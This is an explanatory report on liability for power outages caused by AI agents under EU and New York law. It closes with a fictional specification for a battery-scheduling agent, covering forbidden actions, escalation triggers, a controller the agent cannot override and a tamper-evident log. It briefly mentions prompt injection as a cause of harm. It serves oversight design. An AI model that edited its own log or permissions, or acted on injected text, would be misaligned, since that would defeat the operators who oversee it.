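
The directive helps her in two stages. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the utility to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must then presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

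- The utility fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and she shows that a defect is likely.

The last rule matters most for AI. Under it, the claimant does not have to explain how the model works or how its workings make her case harder to prove. A court can presume that the defect caused the damage on the same basis, or when the damage is typical of the defect. The utility may rebut any of these presumptions.

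Lawyers could argue over whether a fall on dark stairs is a typical result of a switching error. If the court accepts that it is, the landlord's failure to repair the stairs does not reduce what the manufacturers owe her. An attacker's prompt injection would not reduce it either if the agent was defective, but her own carelessness could.

The supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the agent's design or the utility's instructions. Both companies could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That argument will be difficult to make if the defect is a language model misreading data, because this weakness is well known.

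### Losses the directive leaves out

The households' claims are new in practice. The old law excluded the first €500 of property damage, so a household that lost €50 of food could recover nothing. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that this threshold has gone. Hardly anyone will sue for €50, but a consumer organisation could combine 4,000 such claims, worth €200,000 in total.

The factory cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used solely for work. The workers are natural persons, but they cannot claim for lost pay without injury or property damage, because the directive also excludes pure economic loss. A freelancer whose laptop fails could claim for the laptop if she also used it privately, but not for the work files on it.

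Electricity has long been a product in EU law. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable as a manufacturer after a surge damaged a household's appliances. The ruling would help a household whose boiler burned out when the power came back. It probably would not cover losses from the outage itself, because no electricity was delivered that could be defective.

National law may give the factory more. In Germany, if the factory takes power at low voltage, an ordinance presumes that the network operator was negligent but limits what the operator owes. Unless the operator was grossly negligent, the factory would receive at most €5,000 for its machine and nothing for lost production. If the factory proved gross negligence, it could recover the full €300,000 for the machine, but still only €5,000 for lost production.

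### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to claims under national law that depend on somebody's fault, and businesses could have used it as well as individuals. The factory would have gained two advantages:

- **Evidence.** A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.
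- **Causation.** If the factory proved a relevant breach, such as ignoring the instructions for use, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the agent's wrong command.

The causation rule addressed cases where a factory could show that the utility had skipped a compulsory test, but not that the test would have prevented the command that caused the outage. However, the proposal would have made fault easier to prove without increasing the amount a victim could recover, so Germany's €5,000 limits would have remained.

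The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses lost more from the withdrawal than people with injuries or damaged property, who lost little because the new Product Liability Directive gives them similar rules on evidence.

### Which countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Product Liability Directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts. Spain and Portugal, where the 2025 blackout occurred, were among five with no known public progress.

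Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a victim in a country that has missed the deadline for putting it into national law would have to rely on that country's existing law. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the directive where possible. A victim may be able to rely on the directive directly against a state-controlled utility. The EU's top court accepted this kind of claim in 1990 in a case against British Gas.

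The rules will also differ slightly between countries. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which would help victims of complex AI systems. It is unclear whether the directive allows this. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects the first court decisions to show when software errors justify compensation.

### Customers in New York

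New York's law on blackouts comes largely from the outage of 13 July 1977, when lightning struck Con Edison's lines and about three million customers lost power.

A utility's agreement with its customers includes its tariff, the prices and conditions its regulator approves. Con Edison's tariff excluded liability for interruptions caused by ordinary negligence. In *Lo Vico v. Consolidated Edison Co* (1979), New York's Appellate Term upheld this exclusion and overturned awards for food that spoiled in a blackout.

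Con Edison remained liable for gross negligence, which the New York Court of Appeals described in *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co., Inc.* (1981) as a failure to exercise even slight care. Food Pageant, a grocery chain, sued over spoiled food and lost business. It alleged that technicians for the backup gas turbines had gone home and that the man in charge of the system lacked the necessary experience. The jury found gross negligence, and the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the verdict, citing the company's staffing decisions and an employee's failure to reduce the load by disconnecting customers when instructed.

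The households and the factory in the example are customers, so they would have to meet the same standard. A utility that tested its agent and checked each command before release has shown at least slight care, even if the check failed. The customers' case would be stronger if staff had switched off approval requests to save time or ignored earlier errors in the agent's load estimates. Using the agent in untested conditions would resemble putting an unqualified operator in charge.

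Small claims often fail because the customer cannot prove gross negligence. The New York Courts cite a case in which a customer lost an award for a damaged refrigerator for this reason. A later state law requires utilities to reimburse customers for some spoiled food without proof of fault, but only after widespread outages of more than three days.

### People who are not customers

The tenant's position is worse, because her landlord has the contract for lighting the stairs. Julius Strauss, aged 77, was in the same position in 1977. Con Edison supplied his flat under a contract with him, but his landlord paid for power on the stairs. The building's electric pump had stopped, so on the second day of the outage he went to the basement for water and fell on the dark, defective stairs.

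Strauss lost his claim by five votes to two, even though the courts had already established that Con Edison had been grossly negligent. Kaye (1985), in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, wrote for the majority that courts must keep liability within controllable limits. If a tenant could sue, then so could guests, delivery workers and shoppers, and she saw no rational place to stop. She also cited an earlier case in which an explosion cut off a car plant's power and workers could not recover a day's lost pay. The factory workers in the example would lose for the same reason.

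Judge Meyer, dissenting, objected that this rule reduces a company's responsibility as the number of people it injures grows. He wanted Con Edison to prove that the claims would cripple it, because the company could ask its regulator for higher rates. His objection is stronger for a small outage like the one in the example, where the losses total $1.195 million, or about $2.40 per customer for a utility with 500,000 customers. But Kaye intended the rule to apply beyond the 1977 blackout, and later courts have followed it. The New York Appellate Digest reports a case in which an injured man did not count as Con Edison's customer even though he part-owned a building through a housing cooperative.

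The tenant might do better against the supplier of the model, which has no tariff to protect it. New York holds manufacturers strictly liable when their defective products injure bystanders. But she would have to persuade a court that the model is a product, a question American law has not settled, and that the reasoning in Strauss's case does not also protect a utility's suppliers.

### Penalties and delegated tasks

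A utility may also have to pay a penalty under NERC's reliability standards, although the money does not compensate victims. The auditors would need to find a breach of a standard, not just an outage. For example, they might find that nobody had authorised the agent's access to the controls. If the transformer served only a local network below 100 kilovolts, the standards would probably not apply.

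The utility cannot pass this responsibility to its supplier. In Order No. 693, which approved the first 83 mandatory standards in 2007, FERC accepted that a registered company may delegate its tasks but remains responsible for compliance. The supplier of a language model is normally not registered, so NERC would pursue the utility even if an error in the model caused the violation.

The company is also responsible for its employees' actions. In February 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled protective equipment while investigating a faulty switch, and a short circuit then led to a large blackout. The company agreed to pay $25 million, and it would still have been the one to pay if an agent had taken the engineer's place.

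This is a good rule for agents because the utility decides what they may do. But a penalty on the utility gives the supplier no direct reason to improve its model, so the supplier's incentive depends on their contract.

### How contracts move the loss

Suppose the factory in New York proves gross negligence and wins $900,000 from the utility. The utility pays the supplier $150,000 a year, and their contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, a common cap in software contracts. Even if the model alone caused the outage, the utility recovers only $150,000 from the supplier and bears the other $750,000.

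In the EU, such a cap does not bind the victims, and the directive forbids countries from setting a ceiling on product liability. The German tenant can therefore claim her full €80,000 from the supplier. But the two companies can still agree on which of them ultimately bears the cost. If the utility has promised to indemnify the supplier against other people's claims, it reimburses the supplier for the €80,000.

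Indemnifying its supplier could cost a New York utility more than it expects. The tenant cannot sue the utility, but if she wins against the supplier, the supplier can recover the damages from the utility. The utility would then have given up by contract much of the protection the courts gave it. Its lawyers should limit the indemnity to claims caused by the utility's own mistakes.

### Insurance and the 2026 exclusions

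A company's general liability policy normally covers injury to other people and damage to their property. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add generative AI exclusions drafted by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording. One of these removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, defined as a trained model that can create content or responses. An agent built on a language model probably fits this definition. A controller trained only by trial and error, like the one in Xinchang, may not. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to any use of AI, for other kinds of policy such as professional liability.

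A utility might not be covered even without the new wording. Some general liability policies already exclude a failure to supply electricity unless sudden damage to the utility's equipment caused it. In the example, the transformer tripped but was not damaged, so this exclusion would probably apply.

Some insurers now sell utilities specialist cover for AI errors. A utility should check whether a policy covers the specific event it fears. A policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level might pay nothing for one bad command from a model that is usually right.

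### How missing logs decide a case

Suppose the agent assumed that the second transformer was carrying 60 megawatts when it was carrying 85. The utility's database may have given it an old figure, or the model may have misread a correct one. The utility is to blame in the first case, and the supplier may be in the second. The agent's command is the same in both, so only a record of what the agent read can show which happened. The supplier needs that record as much as the utility does, because to defend itself it has to prove that the agent's design or the utility's instructions were at fault.

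In the EU, the effect on victims depends on why the log is missing:

- **The agent never kept one.** The court presumes a defect if the law required logging, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems from December 2027.
- **The utility has the log but withholds it.** The court presumes a defect because the utility has failed to disclose evidence.
- **The utility deleted the log after six months, as the AI Act may allow.** The answer is uncertain. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but a court can order disclosure only of evidence the defendant still has. The tenant would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

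A utility that wants to be able to rebut a presumption should keep its logs for at least three years. Most product claims expire after ten years, so keeping the logs that long would cover them.

In New York, missing records are more likely to help the utility. The factory has to prove gross negligence, and without a log it may not be able to. If the utility destroys records after it has reason to expect a lawsuit, the court can let the jury assume that the records would have hurt the utility's case. But that rule is of little use if the agent never made any records. A utility with a complete log showing that its staff dismissed 11 warnings could lose $900,000, while an equally careless utility with no log might pay nothing. New York's regulator could remove this incentive to avoid keeping logs by making them compulsory for agents that control equipment.

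### Proposals for changing who pays

**Strict liability for the operator.** In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI should pay for harm regardless of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other damage. It makes sense for the utility to pay because it chose the agent's permissions, can prepare a fallback and can spread the cost over its customers. Victims could claim without having to understand the model. The main objection is that the rule would not apply if a tired dispatcher made the same mistake, so the utility might avoid an agent that makes fewer errors than its staff.

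**Liability for the developer.** Only the developer can correct the underlying model, and one correction protects every utility that uses it. In a 2024 paper, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability and punitive damages for certain AI harms, so that developers take account of risks too large for them to pay for afterwards. But a developer may not know that its general-purpose model controls a transformer, and it has no say in whether a dispatcher must approve the command. Faced with liability, it could ban such uses in its terms, which would protect the developer but might not stop them. Developer liability makes most sense for defects that recur across customers, and the EU directive already provides some of it.

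**Agency law.** An employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Courts could treat an AI agent's acts as those of the company that uses it, which would prevent the company from blaming the software. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers. But an employer's liability depends on the employee having done something wrong, and software has no legal duties to break. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, propose judging AI by objective standards of behaviour instead of by its intentions. Even then, New York's blackout victims would gain little, because the tariff already protects a utility from claims over its employees' ordinary negligence.

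**Compulsory insurance.** Countries require drivers to have insurance so that victims are paid even if the driver has no money. This argument also applies well to small aggregators, which could control thousands of batteries and go bankrupt after one serious mistake. Insurers might also refuse cover to companies that keep no logs. However, insurers have few past losses on which to base a price, and a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from forty plants on the same day. Compulsory insurance also achieves nothing where the law imposes no liability, so a New York insurer would have no more reason than the utility to pay the tenant.

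None of these proposals works well for 4,000 claims of 50 euros or dollars. A fixed payment for every outage above a certain length, whatever its cause, would be simpler, much like an imbalance charge. Great Britain already has such payments for long power cuts. At €5 an hour for each home, the six-hour outage would cost the utility €600,000, whether an agent, a dispatcher or a relay caused it. The tenant would still need a claim for her injury. The best basis for that is probably strict liability for the operator, backed by insurance and a right to recover from the developer.

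## A worked specification for one agent

Who pays for an outage often depends on what a company wrote down beforehand, such as what its agent was allowed to do and who had to respond when it escalated a problem. The battery agent below shows how such rules fit together. The agent, the companies and all the numbers are fictional.

In 2028, a network company in the EU supplies a town through a transformer that can carry 60 megawatts, but on hot evenings the town needs more. Four batteries on the town's side of the transformer can each charge or discharge at 10 megawatts and store 20 megawatt-hours (MWh). When they discharge, less power has to pass through the transformer. An AI agent schedules the batteries every 15 minutes.

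The batteries belong to an aggregator, which sells their spare capacity to the system operator as reserve. An integrator, a company that assembles systems from other suppliers' parts, built the agent on a rented language model.

### Published templates

*Policy Cards* (2025) provides a machine-readable form for an agent's rules. It lists allowed and denied actions, when the agent must escalate, any exceptions with their time limits, and the evidence to log. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, asks for more detail on each rule, including its legal or contractual source, the exact test, the point at which software applies the test, and the response to a breach. In his simulated purchasing task, the agent broke no hard rules as long as the tests were exact. He warns that if a rule is badly written, auditors can only check the system against the wrong specification.

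A company also needs to record why it approved an agent. The master's thesis *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026) proposes a record with the reasons for approval, the agent's limits, the monitoring arrangements and every later version. A company should not delegate an action it cannot monitor. Buiting did not test the record on a live agent. Six consultants at the IT company CGI gave their current processes an average score of 2.7 out of 5 for readiness to govern agents, and nobody at CGI had the job of approving an agent's authority.

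The US standards agency, NIST, is still working on agent identity. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how a company can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They consider existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which issues limited access tokens, and SPIFFE, which gives each program a cryptographic identity. The paper covers office work, security and software development, not power grids.

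The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and still invites more. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies must now use for AI.) NIST also plans sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* so far has an outline only for predictive AI.

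### What the battery agent may do

The network company borrows from these templates and from the four-part authorisation in A-CPES. In the table, "binding" means EU law requires such a clause, "guidance" means an official body recommends it, and "proposal" means it comes from researchers or consultants.

| Clause | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own account, with access tokens that expire after 15 minutes | Guidance |
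| Permitted problem | The cheapest battery schedule for the next four hours that keeps the transformer at or below 57 megawatts | Proposal |
| What it may loosen | It may withdraw market promises and lower the batteries' minimum charge from 20% to 10% | Proposal |
| Power and ramp | Up to 10 megawatts per battery, changing by at most 2 megawatts a minute | Proposal |
| Market promises | Up to 25 megawatts in total | Binding, if software places the offers automatically |
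| Readable data | Two transformer sensors, battery charge, forecasts, prices and a structured list of outages | Guidance |
| Forbidden actions | Raising a transformer limit, switching lines, changing its own permissions or editing the log | Proposal for the transformer limit, guidance for permissions and the log |
| Expiry | 31 October 2028 | Guidance |
| Changes that void approval | A new model version, tool, data source or permission, a change to the agent's memory, or a new transformer rating | Mostly proposals |

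The cap on market promises keeps 15 megawatts free for the transformer. REMIT requires such a limit but does not set the number. Like most figures in the specification, the 15 megawatts is an engineering choice that somebody at the network company has to justify.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, recommends short-lived, narrow permissions and points to a standard called Rich Authorization Requests. A token could then permit the agent to "discharge battery 3 at up to 10 megawatts until 17:15" instead of to "control batteries". A stolen copy of the token would be useless within 15 minutes.

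The agent must not read emails or other free text. This limits prompt injection but also removes much of the agent's advantage over an ordinary optimiser. The restriction is probably still the right choice for software that acts without asking for approval each time.

The ban on raising the transformer's limit follows a principle in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that nobody should relax an equipment limit just because a problem is hard to solve. Meng and colleagues, who work at China Southern's research institute, would also bar agents from making operating decisions, which would rule out the battery agent. But they are writing about research assistants, which don't need to control equipment.

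Software outside the agent checks each schedule before releasing it. The network company also assumes the agent might misuse all its permissions at once. If the agent charged all four batteries on a hot evening, it would add 40 megawatts to the transformer's load. The substation therefore has a fixed controller that the agent cannot change. The controller reads the second sensor through its own connection and blocks any charging that would take the flow above 57 megawatts.

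The agent is probably high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the network company must follow the integrator's instructions for use. If the integrator includes the table's limits in those instructions, the company must follow all of them, even the ones that began as proposals.

### When it must call a person

The agent must call the duty network engineer if any of these things happens:

- The two transformer sensors differ by more than 2 megawatts.
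- A measurement is more than 60 seconds old.
- A battery's output differs from its schedule by more than 1 megawatt.
- The flow through the transformer exceeds 59 megawatts.
- The agent finds no schedule within its limits, or the solver fails to finish.

The engineer has five minutes to decide. Acknowledging the call is not enough, because somebody can do that without understanding the problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring both the time to acknowledgement and the time until a person is competently in control.

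*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until a higher authority responds. A purchase order can wait, but batteries keep following their last command while the agent is suspended. The network company therefore puts the five-minute timer in the fixed controller. If nobody has decided when the timer expires, the controller cancels all market promises, stops any charging and discharges the batteries just enough to hold the transformer at 57 megawatts. The controller can maintain this fail-safe state only until the batteries run out.

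The AI Act requires human oversight and a safe stop, but leaves the network company to choose the triggers, the five minutes and the safe state.

### Whether anyone has time to answer

If the network company ran ten such agents at 96 cycles a day each, they would make 960 decisions daily. If each referral took an engineer five minutes, the workload would depend heavily on how many of those decisions the agents referred.

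| Share of decisions referred | Referrals a day | Staff time a day | Referrals answered too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 58 | 4.8 hours | About 13 |
| 20% | 192 | 16 hours | About 106 |

The last column assumes that one engineer is on duty, all ten agents run on the quarter-hour, and they call independently of each other. If two call at once, the engineer finishes the second call after ten minutes, by which time the fixed controller has taken over. At a 20% referral rate, more than half the calls would end in the fail-safe state, even with the engineer at the desk all day.

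Neither rate comes from a working agent. Rafy set the agent in his simulation to pick an unsafe action 6% of the time when nobody was attacking it. The higher rate is close to that of Xia's voltage check, which refused 22% of safe requests near the limit.

Real calls would also cluster. A heatwave could make all ten agents call at five o'clock, and one engineer would need 50 minutes to answer them. Besanson treats escalation as a queue and requires an answer while the action can still be reversed. A company should therefore staff for the busiest hour rather than the average day.

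Too many calls also make approval less careful. NIST compares the problem to attacks that flood people with login requests until they approve one without thinking. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that manage computer networks, advises against repeated requests that contain little information. It found no study mainly about how people work with such an agent over a long period, so the network company would have to collect its own evidence. The company could plant errors on a simulator and also during real shifts, as long as software blocks them from taking effect.

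Staggering the agents' cycles would help on ordinary days. On hot days, combining calls with the same cause would be better, so that the engineer makes one decision about the heatwave instead of ten.

### One bad day

At 5 pm on 8 August 2028, the batteries hold 38 MWh. The agent must leave at least 8 MWh in them even after lowering the minimum charge, so it can use 30 MWh. The table shows how much energy the batteries must supply to keep the transformer's load within 57 MW, the planning limit, or 60 MW, its full rating.

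| Hour | Forecast demand (MW) | To hold 57 MW (MWh) | To hold 60 MW (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00–18:00 | 67 | 10 | 7 |
| 18:00–19:00 | 73 | 16 | 13 |
| 19:00–20:00 | 69 | 12 | 9 |
| 20:00–21:00 | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **41** | **29** |

1. **16:40.** Sensor A freezes at 52 megawatts.
2. **17:00.** Sensor B reads 57 megawatts. The specification requires the agent to plan with the higher reading when the sensors disagree. It finds no workable schedule, even after giving up the 10 megawatts of reserve it had promised for the evening. The batteries are 11 MWh short. It calls the engineer and proposes using the transformer's full rating, which would need only 29 MWh.
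3. **17:05.** The engineer is dealing with a fallen power line and has not answered. The fixed controller takes over and holds the transformer at 57 megawatts.
4. **17:20.** The agent's proposal stops being sufficient. Holding 57 megawatts instead of 60 uses an extra 3 MWh an hour, and the plan had only 1 MWh to spare.
5. **18:15.** The engineer returns, allows the full 60 megawatts and moves 3 megawatts of demand to a neighbouring transformer. The batteries last the evening with 2.5 MWh to spare.

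The second sensor prevented a worse outcome. If the agent had trusted sensor A, it would have underestimated demand by 5 megawatts. It would then have found a schedule that seemed to work, and the transformer would have carried 62 megawatts without anyone being called.

If the engineer had stayed away, the usable energy would have run out at 19:20. The flow would then have jumped to 69 megawatts, and the company would have had to disconnect customers or risk damaging the transformer. The specification should therefore name a second person to call at 17:05.

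The fail-safe state also has a weakness, because its 3-megawatt safety margin used up energy that the town needed later. With a smaller margin, the energy would have lasted longer, but holding the transformer at exactly 60 megawatts leaves no room for a faulty sensor or an incorrect rating. A better remedy is to decide earlier, as with the "flight plans" NIST mentions, which a person approves before the agent starts work. At noon, an engineer could have allowed the agent to use the transformer's full rating between five and nine if no other schedule worked. The agent would still have had to report the faulty sensor, but the town's supply would not have depended on a quick answer.

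### The log entry for 17:00

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 8 August 2028, 17:00:04, cycle 69 of 96 |
| Agent and authority | Battery agent 7, under version 3 of its specification, which the head of network operations signed |
| Software | Versions of the model, instructions, solver and forecasting tool, with random seed 4417 |
| Measurements | Sensor A 52 MW, sensor B 57 MW, batteries holding 38 MWh and discharging at 10 MW |
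| Forecast | 67, 73, 69 and 60 MW for the next four hours |
| Problem posed | Hold 57 MW, with a minimum charge of 10% and no market promises |
| Solver result | No feasible schedule, 11 MWh short |
| Proposal | Hold 60 MW, which needs 29 MWh and an engineer's approval |
| Action | No new command, and a call to the duty engineer, whom the entry names |
| Reasons for the call | Sensors 5 MW apart, and no schedule within the limits |
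| Link | A fingerprint of the previous entry |

The solver's result needs precise wording. Meng and colleagues point out that a failure to converge does not prove the problem is impossible, since the numerical method may have failed. They also recommend keeping failed runs, because a record of only successes makes an agent look more reliable than it is.

The fingerprint in the last row is a short code that software computes from the previous entry, including that entry's own fingerprint. If somebody alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. Rafy's software keeps its log this way, and in a test it detected a deliberate alteration. But somebody who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the network company should regularly deposit the latest one with an outsider.

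An investigator would replay the decision in four steps:

1. Check the log's fingerprints against the outsider's copy.
2. Run the same solver on the recorded problem. It should again find no schedule.
3. Run the same version of the model on the recorded inputs many times, since its answers may vary, and count how often it calls the engineer.
4. Change sensor B to 52 megawatts and run the decision again. The agent should now find a schedule, which would confirm that the second sensor made the difference.

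The replay cannot show why the engineer did not answer, so the investigator also needs the staff rota and a record of whether the call appeared on a screen. The network company keeps the agent's logs for ten years, long enough to cover most product liability claims.

### Who answers for what

| Party | Duty | Evidence it needs | Loss it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network company (operator) | Set the limits, staff the engineer's desk, maintain the sensors and the controller | Rotas, call records, maintenance reports, results of takeover drills | Damage to its transformer, and customers' claims under national law |
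| Model supplier | Keep the agreed version available, give notice of changes, disclose known failures | Version history and test results | Product liability claims if a defect in the model made the agent defective, and its capped share under the contract |
| Integrator | Build the limits, logging and safe stop into the agent, and test them | Design documents, test results, instructions for use | Product liability claims if the agent was defective |
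| Aggregator | Keep the batteries working, sell no more than the agent has released | Offers, meter readings, battery records | Replacement reserve and market charges |

The AI Act and the EU's product liability rules impose several of these duties and losses on the integrator, but the split between the four companies depends mainly on their contracts.

On 8 August the town keeps its power, so the only immediate loss falls on the aggregator, which has to replace 10 megawatts of reserve for two hours. At €40 per megawatt per hour, that costs €800. According to the log, the batteries would have lacked the energy for the reserve even if the sensor had worked and the engineer had been present, though the aggregator may blame either. The contract should therefore leave this loss with the aggregator, which knew that the transformer had priority and could allow for that in its prices.

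If the engineer had not returned and customers had lost power, the network company would have been the most exposed to liability. Its sensor failed, its engineer did not answer and its specification named nobody else to call. The agent followed its instructions, which gives the integrator and the model supplier a good defence. A claimant could still argue that the integrator designed the fail-safe state badly, because holding the transformer at 60 megawatts would have kept the town supplied all evening. The integrator would then need to show that it had tested the 57-megawatt setting against a similar evening, and explain why it had kept the margin.
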